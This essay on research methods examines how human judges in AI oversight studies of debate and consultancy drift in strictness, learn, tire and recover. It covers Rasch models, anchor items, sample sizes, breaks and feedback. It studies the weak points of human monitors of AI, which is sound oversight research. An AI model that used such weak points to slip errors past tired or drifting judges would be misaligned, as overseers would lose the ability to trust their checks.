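Examination boards have long worried about rater drift, a change over days or weeks in how severely a marker scores. Peter Congdon and Joy McQueen tested for it in *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (2000). Sixteen markers scored the writing of 8,285 schoolchildren over seven days, and at the end they marked the first day's scripts again. Ten of the 16 were significantly harsher or more lenient on the last day than on the first.

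George Leckie and Jo-Anne Baird (2011) analysed England's national writing test for 14-year-olds and found no significant drift in one direction, although individual markers' severity was unstable. Some markers become harsher and others more lenient, so their average severity barely changes. A research team that plots only its judges' pooled acceptance rate could miss drift in individual judges for the same reason.

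Exam researchers measure severity with the many-facet Rasch model, which puts the quality of the work and the severity of the marker on one scale. With a term for time, it is

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − γⱼₜ − τₖ,

where Pₖ is the probability that marker j gives script n a score of k on task i in session t. The model compares each score with the one just below it.

- θₙ is the quality of the script. In oversight, it would be how convincing an AI output is.
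- δᵢ is the difficulty of the task, since some essay questions are harder to do well on.
- αⱼ is marker j's average severity. A higher value makes low scores more likely for every script.
- γⱼₜ is how much harsher than usual marker j is in session t. If it is zero in every session, the marker's severity has not drifted.
- τₖ is how hard it is to get from a score of k − 1 to a score of k, whoever the marker is.

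If a judge can only accept or reject, there is a single step, so we can drop τₖ. Suppose γ is 0 and the other terms add up to 1 for some output. The judge then accepts it with probability e / (1 + e), or 73%. If γ rises to 0.5 a week later, the probability of accepting the same output falls to 62%.

When all markers see new scripts each day, the model cannot distinguish harsher marking from weaker scripts, because either could lower every score. Congdon and McQueen avoided this problem by having the first day's scripts marked twice, so the quality of those scripts was the same both times. In an oversight study, anchor items (cases with known answers that recur at different points) serve the same purpose. They also let researchers estimate γ separately for right and wrong outputs. If a judge becomes harsher towards both, their criterion has fallen. If they become harsher towards right outputs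 and more lenient towards wrong ones, they are losing the ability to tell them apart.

A judge can also become erratic without becoming harsher or more lenient. In the Rasch model, γ then stays near zero, and the change shows up only as scores that fit the model's predictions poorly.

### Agreement with one's own earlier answers

Showing the same person a case twice measures stability more directly. Gavin Abercrombie, Verena Rieser and Dirk Hovy argue for this in *Consistency is Key* (2023). Researchers who collect text labels routinely report how much different annotators agree, but their systematic review found that few report whether annotators agree with their own earlier labels. In a related experiment the same year, Abercrombie, Hovy and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran had people label possible hate speech twice, some time apart. People repeated their earlier labels considerably less often than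 dataset builders tend to assume.

Hate speech is partly a matter of opinion, so some of those changes may be honest changes of mind. When a question has one right answer out of two, self-agreement puts a ceiling on accuracy. Each time a judge gives two different answers to the same case, exactly one of them is wrong. If a is the share of cases on which the two answers match, average accuracy over both rounds cannot exceed

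(1 + a) / 2.

A judge with 80% self-agreement is right at most 90% of the time. High self-agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because a judge who makes the same mistakes twice agrees with themselves perfectly. Remembering a case also inflates self-agreement, so the gap between rounds should be long enough for the judge to forget it.

The direction of a judge's changed decisions is better evidence of a shift in standard than their number. Suppose a judge sees 50 consultancies a second time and changes ten decisions. Five changes each way would suggest inconsistency. If nine of the ten went from accepting to rejecting, the judge has probably become stricter, since a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if changes in both directions were equally likely.

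### Refinement or decay

A stricter judge may be a better one. Shreya Shankar and colleagues argue this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of nine practitioners who graded language model outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out what their criteria were. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen, so nobody could have written them down beforehand. Shankar's team calls this criteria drift.

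The same thing could easily happen in debates. A new judge may treat any verified quotation as strong evidence. After 30 cases, the judge may have learned that debaters often quote characters who are lying, and started to ask who is speaking. Holding this judge to the first day's standard would preserve a mistake. Developers also want judges to notice new tricks as the AI systems learn them, which a fixed standard would discourage.

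Even a reasonable change in a judge's standard can do damage. If a team tests consultancy in March and debate in June, a stricter standard in June will look like an effect of the protocol. A model trained on both months' judgments would be rewarded in March for an argument that loses in June. A new rule can also feel sensible to a judge who has only generalised from two memorable cases.

Even when a judge's new standard is an improvement, the team can avoid distorting comparisons between protocols by having judges re-decide the early cases or by testing both protocols in the same weeks. Exam boards have less freedom because they must hold every pupil to the same standard, even if a marker's later standard is better. Oversight of factual questions aims to reach the right answer, so a change of standard is a fault there only if it makes judges wrong more often or spoils a comparison.

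Researchers can test whether a shift in a judge's standard leads to more errors by giving the judge cases with known answers early on and again much later, when the judge is rested, without revealing the answers in between. They then compare only the cases on which the judge's two decisions differ. If there are two possible answers, one of those decisions is right and the other is wrong. If the later decision is right in 30 cases out of 40, the judge has refined their standard. If it is right in only 10, the standard has decayed, and more rest will probably not help because the judge was already rested. A roughly even split means that the judge is inconsistent or has replaced old mistakes with new ones.

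Seeing a case a second time may help a judge, even one who doesn't remember the first. Other judges with the same amount of experience should therefore judge these cases for the first time at the later date. If they also do better than newcomers, the improvement comes from a change in the standard rather than from repetition.

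## Telling learning apart from fatigue

If a judge's accuracy stays level all day, the judge may not have changed, or may have been learning the task and tiring at the same rate. A plot of accuracy against position in the session looks the same in both cases, because each judgment adds both to the judge's experience and to the work done since the last rest. A research team needs a way to tell the two cases apart, because a night's sleep would help a tired judge but not one who hasn't changed.

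### A model of learning and fatigue

The Rasch model, which exam researchers use to measure how severe markers are, needs only a few changes. For one judgment,

ln[P / (1 − P)] = θⱼ − δᵢ + L(n) − F(m) − R,

where P is the probability that judge j decides case i correctly.

- θⱼ is the judge's skill when rested and new to the task.
- δᵢ is the difficulty of the case.
- L(n) is what the judge has learned from n earlier judgments, over all sessions.
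- F(m) is the fatigue from the m judgments since the last rest.
- R is fatigue left over from earlier sessions because the rest was too short.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct judgment, which is 1.10 when P is 75%. Fatigue of 0.25 lowers accuracy from 75% to 70%, but only from 90% to 87.5%. The same fatigue therefore lowers accuracy by fewer percentage points on easy cases.

During a judge's first session, n and m are equal, so researchers can estimate only the difference between L and F. Within each later session, n is larger than m by a fixed amount, so the two still rise together. To separate L from F, researchers need judgments made with the same experience but different amounts of work since the last rest, or the reverse. A rest makes this possible because it resets m to zero without changing n.

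A model for real data should also allow for judges' good and bad days, because with only two sessions a good second day looks like learning. The model in *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (2013) includes random effects for the day and the test. A model of judges may also need to count experience separately for each protocol, since a judge's twentieth judgment can be their second consultancy. When Michael and colleagues began holding regular feedback sessions, their judges were already experienced with debates between people but were still getting used to consultancies and AI debaters.

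Leftover fatigue matters most when breaks are short. *Comparison of online, offline, and hybrid hypotheses of motor sequence learning* fits a model that includes leftover fatigue to data from people who typed short key sequences, either 5 or 15 times between breaks. More fatigue carried over after 15 repetitions with 30-second breaks than after 5 repetitions with 10-second breaks, even though the breaks were also three times as long.

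### Two flat sessions

Suppose a judge works through three blocks of cases, sleeps, and works through three more. Learning adds 4 percentage points per block, fatigue takes 4 away, and sleep removes all the fatigue. (Percentage points are easier to follow here than log-odds.)

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4, after sleep | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning so far | 0 | +4 | +8 | +12 | +16 | +20 |
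| Fatigue | 0 | −4 | −8 | 0 | −4 | −8 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 72% | 72% | 72% |

Accuracy was flat within each session, so a single session would reveal neither learning nor fatigue. The evidence for both is the 12-point jump between sessions. Three blocks of learning produced that jump, or 4 points per block, so fatigue must have lowered accuracy by 4 points per block to keep it flat within each session.

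This calculation assumes that the judge recovers fully. If the judge has built up 12 points of fatigue by the end of block 3 and sleep removes only half of it, accuracy in session two is 66% throughout. A judge who gains 2 points per block from learning, loses 2 to fatigue and recovers fully would produce the same figures. A longer rest could distinguish these judges, because only the one with leftover fatigue should do better after it.

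### Other explanations for the jump

The cases in session two may have been easier, or the debaters arguing for the wrong answers less convincing. The judge may also have improved overnight, because the theory of consolidation holds that the brain strengthens a new skill during rest. The judge in the example might then have neither learned nor tired on the first day, and gained all 12 points while asleep.

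Psychologists have long disagreed about similar jumps in typing experiments, where people slow down as they repeat a sequence and are faster again after a break. Gupta and Rickard (2022), in *Dissipation of reactive inhibition is sufficient to explain post-rest improvements*, tested whether this gain is only recovery from fatigue. They had 159 people type 4-1-3-2-4 with the left hand for six minutes in all, in bursts of 10 or 30 seconds with breaks of 10 or 30 seconds. Everyone then spent five minutes adding numbers before a final test.

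The gain was largest after long bursts with short breaks. After short bursts with long breaks there was no detectable gain, presumably because no fatigue remained. If the gain came only from consolidation during those five minutes, it should have been the same in all four groups, since they had practised and rested for equally long. Gupta and Rickard acknowledge that a more elaborate consolidation theory would also fit. If people also consolidate during the breaks between bursts, those with more break time would have less left to gain at the end.

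In *Micro-offline gains do not reflect offline learning during early motor skill acquisition*, people typed faster after short breaks than before them even when the sequences were random, so they had no sequence to learn. A study of judges could include a similar control, such as short blocks of a simple proofreading task the judges had already mastered. Improvement on that task after a rest would have to come mostly from recovery.

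*Probabilistic Motor Sequence Yields Greater Offline and Less Online Learning* favours learning during rest, partly because people slowed down while practising a partly random sequence but not a fixed one. However, the fixed sequence may have been easier to learn, and fast learning can hide fatigue. The same objection applies to one argument in *Task Complexity Modulates Sleep-Related Offline Learning in Sequential Motor Skills*, where the researchers doubt that fatigue explains an overnight gain because performance was still rising at the end of practice. Performance can rise despite fatigue if learning outpaces it. The researchers make a stronger point about an earlier study, which tested people 15 minutes after practice, when this kind of fatigue should have lifted, and so provides a rested baseline for the next test.

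Judges could likewise take a short test in the evening, after a few hours off, and another the next morning. An improvement by the evening would suggest recovery, and a further improvement by morning would suggest consolidation. The tests would not separate the two cleanly, because fatigue from a day of reading may take longer to lift than fatigue from a few minutes of typing.

### Keeping the cases comparable

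Shuffling the cases separately for each judge makes early and late cases equally hard on average, so any trend in accuracy must come from the judges. Reyes (2023), in *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital*, applied this idea to 15 million students taking Brazil's college admission exam. The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions on each of two days, and students randomly receive one of four booklets each day, with the same questions in different orders. Moving a question one place later reduced the share of correct answers by 0.08 percentage points. Over a full day this comes to 7.1 points, a large fall given that students answered only 34.3% of the questions correctly.

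Question order varies between booklets only within each subject, so a question can move by at most 44 places, and the figure for the whole day assumes that the decline continues at the same rate. It is also a net figure, because any learning during the exam would offset some of the effect of fatigue. Students who know the format and get no feedback presumably learn little about it in a day, so most of the decline is probably fatigue, although some may come from running short of time. Judges who are still learning would show a smaller decline for the same fatigue.

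Reyes also fitted a separate line to each student's performance over the test, adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. The slope measures the student's endurance, and the rest of the score measures ability without fatigue. A research team could do the same for judges, but it would need many decisions from each one. For a judge who is right 88% of the time and decides 47 cases, as in the test phase run by Khan and colleagues, the change in accuracy from the first half to the second has a margin of error of about plus or minus 19 percentage points.

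An anchor item is a case shown early to some judges and late to others. Because the case is the same, difficulty stays constant without relying on averages, and any difference comes from the case's position. *Does it matter if you answer slowly?* (2010) placed one test question first, ninth, seventeenth or twenty-fifth. People took twice as long to answer it when it came first as in any other position. If judges are also slow at the start, an analyst who compares the first few cases with the rest could mistake settling in for learning.

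Anchor items are also useful when the questions, models or prompts change between experiments, as they did in Khan's. Two sets of anchor items could have shown whether the judges improved between November and January, without any judge seeing a question twice. Half the judges would see set A in November and set B in January, and the other half would see them in the reverse order. This works best with finished transcripts, because in an interactive debate each judge's questions change the arguments. Anchor items cannot separate the effects of experience and fatigue within a session, so to do that researchers have to vary when judges rest.

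### Equal totals in long or short sessions

Psychologists call practice "massed" when it includes little or no rest, and "spaced" or "distributed" when it is broken up by rests. *Mind the gap* points out that these terms are relative and have no strict definitions. If two groups judge the same number of cases, one in long sessions and the other in short ones, they gain equal experience but differ in fatigue.

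In the example above, a judge who did all six blocks without a rest would still be at 60% in block 6, compared with 72% for the judge who slept halfway. After another night's sleep, both would be at 84%. Their equal scores when rested show that they learned the same amount, so the gap in block 6 measures fatigue.

*Spaced practice and reactive inhibition have limited or no effects* (Gupta and Rickard, 2026) reports almost this pattern. In the first experiment, everyone typed a five-key sequence correctly 175 times. One group worked in 35 bouts of five with 30-second breaks, and the other in seven bouts of 25 with 10-second breaks. By the end of training, the second group was slower by 0.54 standard deviations. Both groups then added numbers for 15 minutes and took the same typing test, where the difference was only 0.14 and not significant. In a second experiment with a nine-key sequence,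 the difference was 0.68 at the end of training and 0.15 on the test.

These results do not rule out a small benefit of spacing for learning. They also do not quite rule out a small harm, because the spaced group made more typing errors on the final test and may have been rushing. In earlier research on skills such as printing letters and balancing on a board, spacing helped learning in some studies, hurt it in others, and made no difference in the rest. A meta-analysis by Lee and Genovese concluded that massed practice harms both performance and learning, but Gupta and Rickard consider the evidence inconclusive.

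With factual material, performance at the end of practice can mislead in the opposite direction. *Very Similar Spacing-Effect Patterns in Very Different Learning/Practice Domains* reports a vocabulary experiment in which people who repeated the words at short intervals did best at the end of practice. A day later, the groups with intervals of 7 minutes, 20 minutes and 12 hours did about equally well. After one week and after four weeks, the 12-hour group did clearly better than the rest.

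Learning to judge debates is more like learning vocabulary than learning to type, since judges need to remember which kinds of argument have misled them. Judges who work in short sessions may therefore learn more from the same cases, which would lead to a higher score on the final test. The schedules should also cover the same weeks. Otherwise, one group has longer to think about the task between sessions, or to forget it.

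### Randomly timed breaks and rested retests

Software can also give some judges a break after their tenth case and others after their twentieth. At case 11, all the judges have had the same amount of practice but only some have just rested, so the difference in accuracy between the two groups measures how much fatigue the break removed. The timing has to be random, because judges who choose their own breaks will probably take them when they are doing badly, and they may have improved afterwards even without a break.

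Breaks can themselves worsen performance. In the experiments in *Reward learning and working memory*, people learned which pictures led to rewards, and they performed worse immediately after brief interruptions. A judge who returns from a break may have to recall what a good argument looks like, which would hide some of the recovery from fatigue. Researchers can estimate this effect by analysing the first case or two after a break separately. Judges who know a break is coming may also try harder, or less hard, until it arrives.

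A rested retest compares a judge's performance on the last cases of a session with performance on similar cases after a long rest. An improvement suggests that part of the earlier loss was temporary, while a deficit that persists points to a change in standard or a lasting loss of interest. Consolidation can add to the improvement, and forgetting can reduce it. Familiarity with the test also raises scores. In *Quantification of practice effects in a self-administered online cognitive pre-screening test*, people with signs of cognitive impairment finished a same-day retest at least two minutes faster on average, while healthy people sped up by no more than one minute. A retest for judges should therefore use new cases, and a comparison group should take it without first working a long session.

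### Varied start times

If all judges start at nine o'clock, they reach their thirtieth case in the afternoon, when they might have been less alert even without working. Randomly assigning some judges to start at noon separates the effect of time of day from that of time on task, because at three o'clock some have been working for three hours and others for six. Andersson's team used overlapping nursing shifts in Sweden in the same way.

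A judge who begins at noon may already be tired from a shift elsewhere, so it helps to ask about sleep and other work at the start of each session. Even with varied start times, experience and fatigue rise together, so this design has to be combined with one of the others.

### One judgment per person

Carro and colleagues used each judge only once, which avoids the problem of learning and fatigue but does not solve it. L, F and R in the model are then all zero, so the result is a useful baseline for studies that employ the same judges for weeks.

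A variation could measure fatigue almost on its own. Participants would read and summarise unrelated articles for either ten minutes or three hours, assigned at random, and then judge one debate. The two groups would differ in how tired they were, but no one in either would have judged a debate before. Three hours of summarising might still improve participants' reading or annoy them, and more people would drop out of the three-hour group.

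### When tired or weak judges leave

When weaker judges drop out early, a group can seem to improve even if no individual does. If half the judges are right 90% of the time and half are right 70% of the time, average accuracy is 80%. If half of the weaker judges leave at midday and the others stay equally accurate, the afternoon average rises to about 83%, which looks like learning. If everyone who stays loses 3 points to fatigue, the average is about 80% again, and the fatigue doesn't show.

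Comparing each judge's afternoon scores with their own morning scores removes this error, but it does not help when judges leave because they are getting tired. Suppose fatigue lowers half the judges' scores by 10 points and does not affect the rest, so the average loss is 5 points. If four-fifths of the affected judges leave before the afternoon test, the average loss among those who remain is only 1.7 points.

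Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they follow patients for years. In *Pattern and Rate of Cognitive Decline in Cerebral Small Vessel Disease*, 38% of patients dropped out, and those who did tended to be older, be more disabled and have poorer cognition. The researchers expect this made the average decline look slightly smaller than it was.

Weighting can correct for departures that the analyst can predict from the records. The analyst estimates how likely each judge was to stay, given their accuracy, speed and hours so far, and weights those who stayed by one divided by that probability. In the example with strong and weak judges, each weak judge had a 50% chance of staying, so those who stayed count twice, and the afternoon average returns to 80%. This fails if judges leave for reasons the records do not show, such as a headache.

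Researchers should therefore also test how much their conclusion depends on the people who left. In *COCHLEA*, a study of older adults with hearing loss, 54 people with cochlear implants withdrew, 40 of them at the first assessment because they found it too demanding. Leaving those 40 out of the analysis hardly changed the results, so their first scores did not distort the averages. But this doesn't show how they would have scored later. A stricter test is to assume that everyone who left would have declined by, say, 10 points more than similar people who stayed, and check whether the conclusion still holds.

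Unequal amounts of practice cause a related bias. In *Practice Effects of Mobile Tests of Cognition, Dexterity, and Mobility*, patients with multiple sclerosis repeated a finger-pinching test on their phones between 5 and 416 times. Their scores rose by 54.2% on average from first to last, but for many of them the last test came early. The researchers therefore fitted curves that level off, and estimated an eventual gain of 86.2%. For judges, such a curve could be

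L(n) = A × (1 − 2^(−n/h)),

where A is the eventual gain and h is the number of judgments needed to achieve half of it. On the phone tests, h was between 11 and 28. If judges learn at a similar rate, they could still be improving noticeably well into a series of 47 cases.

It is better to keep judges from leaving early than to correct for their absence afterwards. Paying a bonus for finishing, whatever the score, would help. It would also help to ask judges who want to stop to complete a few last cases first, since the analysis would otherwise lack data from these judges at that point.

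### How many judgments a study needs

The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of judgments needed at each position:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The figure 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For a fall from 75% to 70%, N is about 1,250, so the test needs about 2,500 judgments in all.

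This assumes that the judgments are independent, but twenty judgments by one person tell a researcher less than twenty by different people. If different judges provide the early and late judgments, the number needed rises by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)ρ,

where k is the number of judgments per judge and ρ is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from differences between judges. Michael and colleagues estimate that judges' skill has a variance of 0.2 on the log-odds scale, which makes ρ about 0.04 at these levels of accuracy. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 19 people, who varied much more in consultancies with an AI.

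If the same judges provide both early and late judgments, stable differences in skill cancel out, but judges also differ in how quickly they tire. With τ as the standard deviation of their individual changes in accuracy, the number of judges needed is

J = [2.80 / (p₁ − p₂)]² × {τ² + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / k}.

The table assumes 20 judgments per judge at each position.

| | Judges in total | Judgments at each position |
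|---|---|---|
| All judgments independent | not applicable | 1,250 |
| Different judges early and late, ρ = 0.04 | 220 | 2,200 |
| Same judges, τ = 5 points | 71 | 1,420 |
| Same judges, τ = 10 points | 94 | 1,880 |

Adding cases cannot make up for having too few judges. Khan's team had 21 judges, but if τ is 10 points, a study needs at least 32 to detect a 5-point fall, however many cases each judge decides.

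Published studies are also less informative than their total numbers of judgments suggest, because they spread those judgments over all positions instead of collecting them only at the first and last. If accuracy falls steadily by 5 points over a series, the average difference between its two halves is only 2.5 points. Fitting a straight line to all positions is more efficient than comparing halves, but detecting a decline from 75% to 70% this way still takes about 7,500 independent judgments.

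Khan and colleagues collected 953 judgments in their test phase. Given that number and their overall accuracy of 83%, accuracy would have to fall steadily by about 12 percentage points from the first case to the last for a researcher to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline. Pooling all 3,315 judgments from their first eight experiments would lower this threshold to about 6 points. For the 413 judgments that Michael and colleagues collected, it is about 19 points. Carro's 507 judgments can't reveal a trend because each judge made only one. These thresholds assume independent judgments, so the real ones are probably higher. A moderate decline could have gone undetected in any of the studies where judges made more than one judgment.

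### An example protocol

To separate learning from fatigue, a study could recruit 240 judges, train them for a week, and assign half to long sessions and half to short ones. Everyone would judge the same 112 debates in random order. They would read finished transcripts, so that the arguments stay the same, and receive no feedback, to limit learning. The debates should be hard enough that a rested judge is right about 75% of the time, which leaves room for accuracy to rise or fall.

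| Working day | Long sessions | Short sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | none | 8 cases a day |
| 4 | 32 cases | 8 cases |
| 5 to 7 | none | 8 cases a day |
| 8 | 32 cases | 8 cases |
| 9 to 11 | none | 8 cases a day |
| 12 | 32 cases | 8 cases |
| Final test, after one night or three | 16 cases | 16 cases |

On days 4, 8 and 12, the last eight cases of the long session bring a judge's total to 32, 64 and 96 judgments. The short session on the same day brings judges in the other group to the same total. The groups therefore have equal experience in these three sets of eight judgments, but before each set, the long-session group has already judged 24 cases that day, which takes about three and a half hours at nine minutes a case.

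Each long session would start at 9 a.m. or noon, chosen at random. The short sessions on those days would start at about 12:55 or 3:55 p.m., so that both groups judge the critical cases at the same hours. The software would also randomly place a 20-minute break after case 8 or case 16 of each long session.

With 24 judgments per judge and a ρ of 0.04, each group needs 100 judges to detect a fall from 75% to 70%. Recruiting 240 would leave enough judges if one in six dropped out. At the $35 an hour that Khan's judges received, the roughly 4,000 hours of judging would cost about $141,000. A team with less money could look only for larger effects.

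The researchers would publish their analysis plan before collecting data. The main test would compare the two groups on the 24 critical judgments, using a logistic regression with random intercepts for judges and questions. It would analyze all judges in the group they were assigned to. The researchers would report the difference in percentage points with a 95% interval. They would call the effect of long sessions small only if the whole interval lay within 5 points of zero, since a wide interval that includes zero doesn't show that there is no effect.

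The plan would also name the secondary comparisons:

- Learning is the rise in accuracy from the first eight cases of day 4 to the first eight of day 12 in the long-session group, when judges have just started work both times.
- The effect of a break is the difference in cases 9 to 16 between judges who have just had one and judges who have not.
- Leftover fatigue would appear as higher accuracy in the final test after three nights than after one, though forgetting could offset it.

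The study would keep judgments that were too quick or careless, because these may be symptoms of fatigue. The main analysis would weight judges by their probability of staying. A second version would assume that the judges who left had fallen 10 points further than similar judges who stayed.

The main comparison still has one weakness. By day 4, the short-session group has slept three times since its first case and the long-session group has not slept since its own, so overnight consolidation could produce the same gap as fatigue. The final test, which the long-session group takes after three nights' rest, helps separate the two. If the groups are then equally accurate, the extra nights probably made little difference, and fatigue probably caused most of the earlier gap. If the long-session group is still behind, long sessions have probably reduced what the judges learned.

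## Session length, breaks and feedback

If judges get worse as the day goes on, a research team can give them breaks, feedback on their performance, different pay or shorter days. Few studies compare these remedies. In *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, Prendez (2026) reviewed 52 studies of ways to keep people vigilant and sorted the remedies into 18 kinds. Electrical brain stimulation and physical exercise had seven studies each, while breaks had two and monetary rewards had one. The search terms excluded papers on fatigue, which may explain why so few studies of breaks were found. Prendez also excluded studies with non-significant results, so the review cannot show which remedies work best. Prendez instead rated the remedies by how easily people could keep using them without outside help, and breaks rated highly.

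### What breaks restore

Short breaks make people feel better, but the evidence that they improve performance is weak. In *Give me a break!*, Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues (2022) combined 22 samples, totalling 2,335 people, to compare those who took a break of up to ten minutes with a control group. The breaks raised vigour by 0.36 standard deviations and lowered fatigue by 0.35. Performance rose by 0.16, not significantly different from zero. The p-value of 0.116 implies a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.36, so a useful effect is still possible. If judges' scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.16 would raise them by 1.6 points.

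Performance improved significantly only on less demanding tasks, and it improved more after longer breaks. Albulescu's team suggests that people may need more than ten minutes to recover from very demanding work, which probably includes judging debates. A judge could therefore return from a short break feeling fresher but judge no better. Much of the research on breaks at work would not detect this, because it measures only how people feel. *Individual Determinants of Rest-Break Behavior in Occupational Settings*, for example, cites evidence that students felt less tired for at least 20 minutes after a break in a lecture. It also cites evidence that surgeons felt less tired after a three-hour operation if they had taken several short breaks.

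Longer breaks may help only for a while. In *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement*, people rested for 15 minutes in the middle of a long task. They responded faster just after the break but showed no significant recovery by the end of the session. An earlier experiment by the same group found no significant benefit from five minutes of rest. Lim and Kwok compared breaks of three lengths and found that longer breaks restored performance more, but that it then declined more steeply. The steeper decline does not necessarily mean that long breaks do harm, since performance that has recovered more has more room to decline.

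Much shorter pauses can work on simple tasks. In *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, performance recovered after one-minute breaks between blocks. But a team that tests breaks should score all the cases that follow, since a benefit in the next case or two may not last. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* points out that classic detection tasks measure recovery less reliably than fast, self-paced tests because they record so few responses. Judging debates produces even fewer, so a test of breaks needs many judges.

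A judge who decides six cases an hour gives up one case by taking a ten-minute break. At 75% accuracy, the judge gets 1.5 more of the six cases right than someone guessing would. Matching that margin with five cases requires 80% accuracy, so an hourly break has to raise accuracy by five percentage points to make up for the lost case. A team with a fixed set of cases may accept a smaller gain, because each break costs only about $6 in wages at the $35 an hour that Khan's judges received.

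Judges may also skip breaks if they have the choice. *An Ongoing Partnership*, an article from the American College of Radiology, reports that most radiologists in its research took none, mainly because breaks would have lengthened their working day. A team that wants judges to rest should pay for break time and have the software lock them out during it.

### Brief diversions

Diverting people for a few seconds takes less time than resting them, but it is a doubtful substitute. Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras reported in 2011 that detection did not decline during a long watch if people twice stopped to answer a question about digits they were remembering. Later papers, including *Sustaining student concentration*, a study of university classes, still cite this result in support of short breaks and changes of task. But William Helton and Paul Russell did not find the benefit when they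 tested brief diversions in 2012, and in 2015 they reported that plain rest restored detection better than switching to another task.

Diversions may help keep paid online workers from quitting early. In 2015, Peng Dai and colleagues inserted short pieces of entertainment into long series of crowd tasks. Workers stayed longer, and the quality of their work was about the same. This would help a study in which tired judges tend to leave early, but it is not evidence that diversions restore accuracy. Online workers also take their own breaks between tasks, so software should record idle time. Otherwise, steady accuracy could be mistaken for endurance.

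### Recovery after lunch in a radiology department

Jan Vosshenrich and colleagues, at the University Hospital Basel, looked for signs of fatigue in 117,402 reports that radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) had drafted and senior staff had then corrected. They measured how much of each draft survived with the Jaccard coefficient,

J = words found in both versions / words found in either version,

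which is 1 if the staff changed nothing. The longer residents had been at work, the more the staff changed. On Fridays, average similarity fell from 0.85 at 8 a.m. to 0.69 at 5 p.m.

RSNA's *Study Shows Fatigue Affects Quality of Radiology Resident Reporting* describes a temporary rise in similarity after lunch, and another when a rested resident joined an overlapping shift. Mou and colleagues used the published curves to simulate an expert who tires, and they note that the midday recovery weakened towards the end of the week. This is consistent with a lunch break relieving some of the day's fatigue but little of what has built up since Monday.

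However, similarity is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because a missed fracture may need only one new sentence, while a correct but clumsy report may need a dozen changes. Harder scans may arrive later in the day, and tired senior staff may correct less, which would hide part of the decline. The rise when a rested resident arrives could come entirely from that person's own reports, without any recovery in the tired residents. Lunch breaks were not assigned at random, so their effect cannot be separated from that of the time of day.

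*Fatigue in radiology* describes an experiment in which Krupinski and colleagues tested accuracy itself. Forty radiologists and residents looked for fractures in 60 cases before a day of clinical work and again after one. The area under the curve, which combines hits and false alarms, fell from 0.885 to 0.852. It equals the chance of picking the abnormal case out of a random pair of one normal and one abnormal case, so it is comparable to accuracy in a debate. By that measure, accuracy was 3.3 percentage points lower after a full day of work.

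### Feedback

Feedback might prevent a decline in vigilance by motivating people, or by showing them that their performance has started to fall. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested feedback in three experiments in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. Students watched characters appear for 40 milliseconds each, about one a second, and pressed a key for a zero but not for a D or a backward D. Everyone had a ten-second pause after every 90 characters. During the pause, students who received feedback read their score for that block, which was their hit rate minus their false-alarm rate.

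The table shows how far sensitivity (d′) fell from the first block to the last. The unit, d_z, is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes.

| Experiment | Students | Length | Fall without feedback | Fall with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 595 | 9 minutes | 0.60 | about zero |
| 2 | 99 | 18 minutes | 1.09 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 281 | 18 minutes | significant | significant, and no smaller |

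In the first two experiments, feedback also reduced the shift towards reporting fewer targets. The students without feedback got worse despite their pauses, so ten seconds of rest every two minutes was not enough for this task.

The first experiment's overall result overstates how well feedback prevented decline, because part of the effect was an early improvement that offset the later loss. Students who saw their score improved by 0.23 between the first and second blocks, while the others got worse by 0.22. From the second block to the last, sensitivity still fell by 0.27 with feedback, compared with 0.50 without it. There was no significant early improvement in the second experiment, so the gap between 1.09 and 0.40 is better evidence that feedback helps people keep up their performance.

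Robison and colleagues designed the third experiment to test whether the benefit outlasts the feedback. One group received scores throughout, another only in the first half and a third not at all. The scores made no difference, even while students were receiving them. These students attended a much more selective university than those in the first experiment and scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher on reasoning tests. In an unplanned analysis, feedback helped students with low reasoning scores most and those with the highest scores hardly at all. Ability may not fully explain the difference between the experiments, because the laboratory had also changed. But Khan's team selected its judges for skill, and feedback may not keep judges selected that way alert.

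The experiments do not show why feedback works. In the third, motivation fell equally in all groups, but feedback had no effect there, so the result is little evidence about why it works elsewhere. Older studies that Robison's team reviews found that even false feedback, unrelated to a person's real score, could help. In one experiment on reaction times, people who rated their own performance declined less, much like people who received objective feedback. Judges could stop after every ten cases and estimate how many they got right. This takes seconds and reveals no answers, although it may help less with slow decisions than with fast reactions.

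Judges can also learn from accurate feedback. Teo and colleagues trained soldiers to detect improvised bombs, and those who had received feedback did better on a later test without it, though their performance still declined during the test. In a study of fatigue, such learning can offset the decline being measured and make long sessions look harmless.

Judges learn less from a score for each block than from the answer to each case, and a score from a small block is mostly noise. A judge who is steadily right 75% of the time will get six or fewer out of ten about 22% of the time, and nine or ten about 24% of the time. Such a judge could easily change a sound method after one unlucky block. Answers to individual cases also let judges see how reliable the AI is, which reduced reliance on a bad adviser in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Teams that mainly want good oversight should therefore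 reveal the answers, but teams that want to measure fatigue should withhold them, or at least give the same feedback to judges with long and short sessions.

Developers who check real AI outputs often don't know the correct answers. They can give judges feedback only on cases where they do, such as errors they planted themselves.

### Planted errors, attention checks and pay

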